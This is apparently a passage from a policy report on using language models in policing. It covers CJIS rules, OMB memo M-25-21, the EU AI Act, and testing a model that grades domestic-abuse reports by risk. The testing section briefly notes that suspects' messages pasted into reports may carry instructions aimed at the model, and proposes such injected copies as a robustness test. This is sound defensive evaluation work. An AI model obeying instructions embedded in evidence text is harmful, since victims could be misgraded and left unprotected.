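The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2024) sets minimum security requirements for criminal justice information. It also applies to private companies with access to that information, so a language-model company that received the information would have to comply. Mondaq's *FBI has updated the Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* describes a yearly self-audit and a formal audit every three years. The current version, 6.1, dates from June 2026 and has 473 pages, according to SaltyCloud's *CJIS Security Policy* (2026).

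The policy's definition of this information, quoted in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025), centres on data that the FBI provides, such as identity and case histories. An officer's report on a domestic incident may therefore fall outside it. But if the officer pastes in the suspect's record from an FBI database, at least that part is covered. A department that sends whole case files to a hosted model would probably send such records too.

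The policy can also limit where a model runs. Version 5.9 allowed cloud storage of this information only in the United States, its territories, tribal lands and Canada. A department would need to check the current wording before choosing a data centre.

A model could meet these security rules and still miss half the threats it reads. Federal requirements for accuracy come from a separate memorandum, M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies, but not city or county police, to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight.

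A federal agency can avoid the testing requirement by classing a system as "not high-impact". DHS did this with the ICE tip tool, and analysts review that tool's output. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an analyst's involvement alone would not exempt a system. The European approach seems safer, because an analyst who makes the final decision may still miss the model's mistakes.

### A hosted model for domestic-abuse reports

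Suppose an EU police force wants to use a company's hosted model to grade domestic-abuse reports as high, medium or standard risk. The system would be high-risk under the AI Act, with no exemption, because it profiles people. The European Commission warns that victims could be left without protection if such a system produces false negatives and officers rely on it too much. If the force itself adapted a general model for this task, it would probably take on the supplier's duties as well as the user's.

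**Testing.** The force would first need to decide how many missed high-risk reports it could accept, since Article 15 gives no figure. Officers would then grade a random sample without seeing the model's labels. If the model caught all 59 of the high-risk reports in the sample, the force could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such reports. A model that missed 5% would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 59:

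0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

To show that it misses fewer than 1% of high-risk reports, the model would have to catch 299 out of 299 in a test, and a refusal should count as a miss. If one report in ten is high-risk, officers would need to grade about 3,000 reports to find that many.

The force should then make altered copies of these reports and compare the model's answer for each copy with its answer for the original. Some copies would contain typing errors and shorthand, and some would change the victim's ethnicity. Others would add a message from the suspect that contains an instruction to the model, because officers often copy threatening messages into a report as evidence. An abuser may also call the police first and pose as the victim. Rewording tests can't detect that, so officers would need to check earlier incidents.

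Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires users of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Many criminal trials and reviews after a killing happen later than that. A police force would be wise to keep the logs for longer if data-protection law allows it, and to record the model's version, the prompt, the full reply and the officer's own grade. These logs would be as sensitive as the reports.

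The force must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the regulator. The force does not have to report sensitive operational data, so the regulator might not see the texts that caused the failure. The force must not use the system until the system is on the EU's register, but police entries are in a section closed to the public.

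**Data location.** EU law allows the force to have an outside company run the model under contract, but sending records outside the EU brings further conditions. The force could keep names, addresses and unneeded medical details on its own system and send only the remaining text. If removing those details also removed the evidence of danger, as may have happened with the UK logs, running the model inside a secure system would be easier to justify.

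An officer should set the final grade and decide what protection the victim needs. Officers should also read every report, using the model only to set the reading order. This is feasible for many forces at about 55 reports a day.

Officers may still trust the label too much, which is why Ogbonna and colleagues call human checking fragile. Under the AI Act, the people overseeing a system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. But awareness is hard to verify, and a trained officer may still accept a wrong label at the end of a long shift.

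The force could test whether the model's grades mislead officers by giving the same reports to two groups and showing the grades to only one. If officers who see a wrong "standard" grade miss more high-risk cases than officers who see no grade, the model is making their judgment worse, and the force should have them grade each report before they see the model's grade.
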